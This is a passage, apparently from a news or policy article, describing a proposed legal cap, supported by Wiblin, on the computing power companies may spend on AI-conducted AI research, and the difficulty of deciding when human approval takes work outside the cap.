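None of this is law. According to Wiblin, who supports the plan, the legislature was due to return on 7 December and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

Wiblin describes the cap as a limit on how much computing power a company may use to have AI do AI research. It is the closest any of these governments has come to proposing a numerical limit on frontier AI development itself. An inspector can measure the computing power a data centre uses, so the cap is easier to check than a promise about "dramatic acceleration".

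Deciding which computing counts is harder. Suppose a company may use 20 per cent of its computing power for this purpose. If a model designs and runs an experiment alone, the computing it uses clearly counts towards the cap. But if an engineer approves the experiment first, the company could classify the same work as human research with AI assistance. The state would therefore have to define how much human involvement takes work outside the cap, and check that people were doing more than approving whatever the model suggested.
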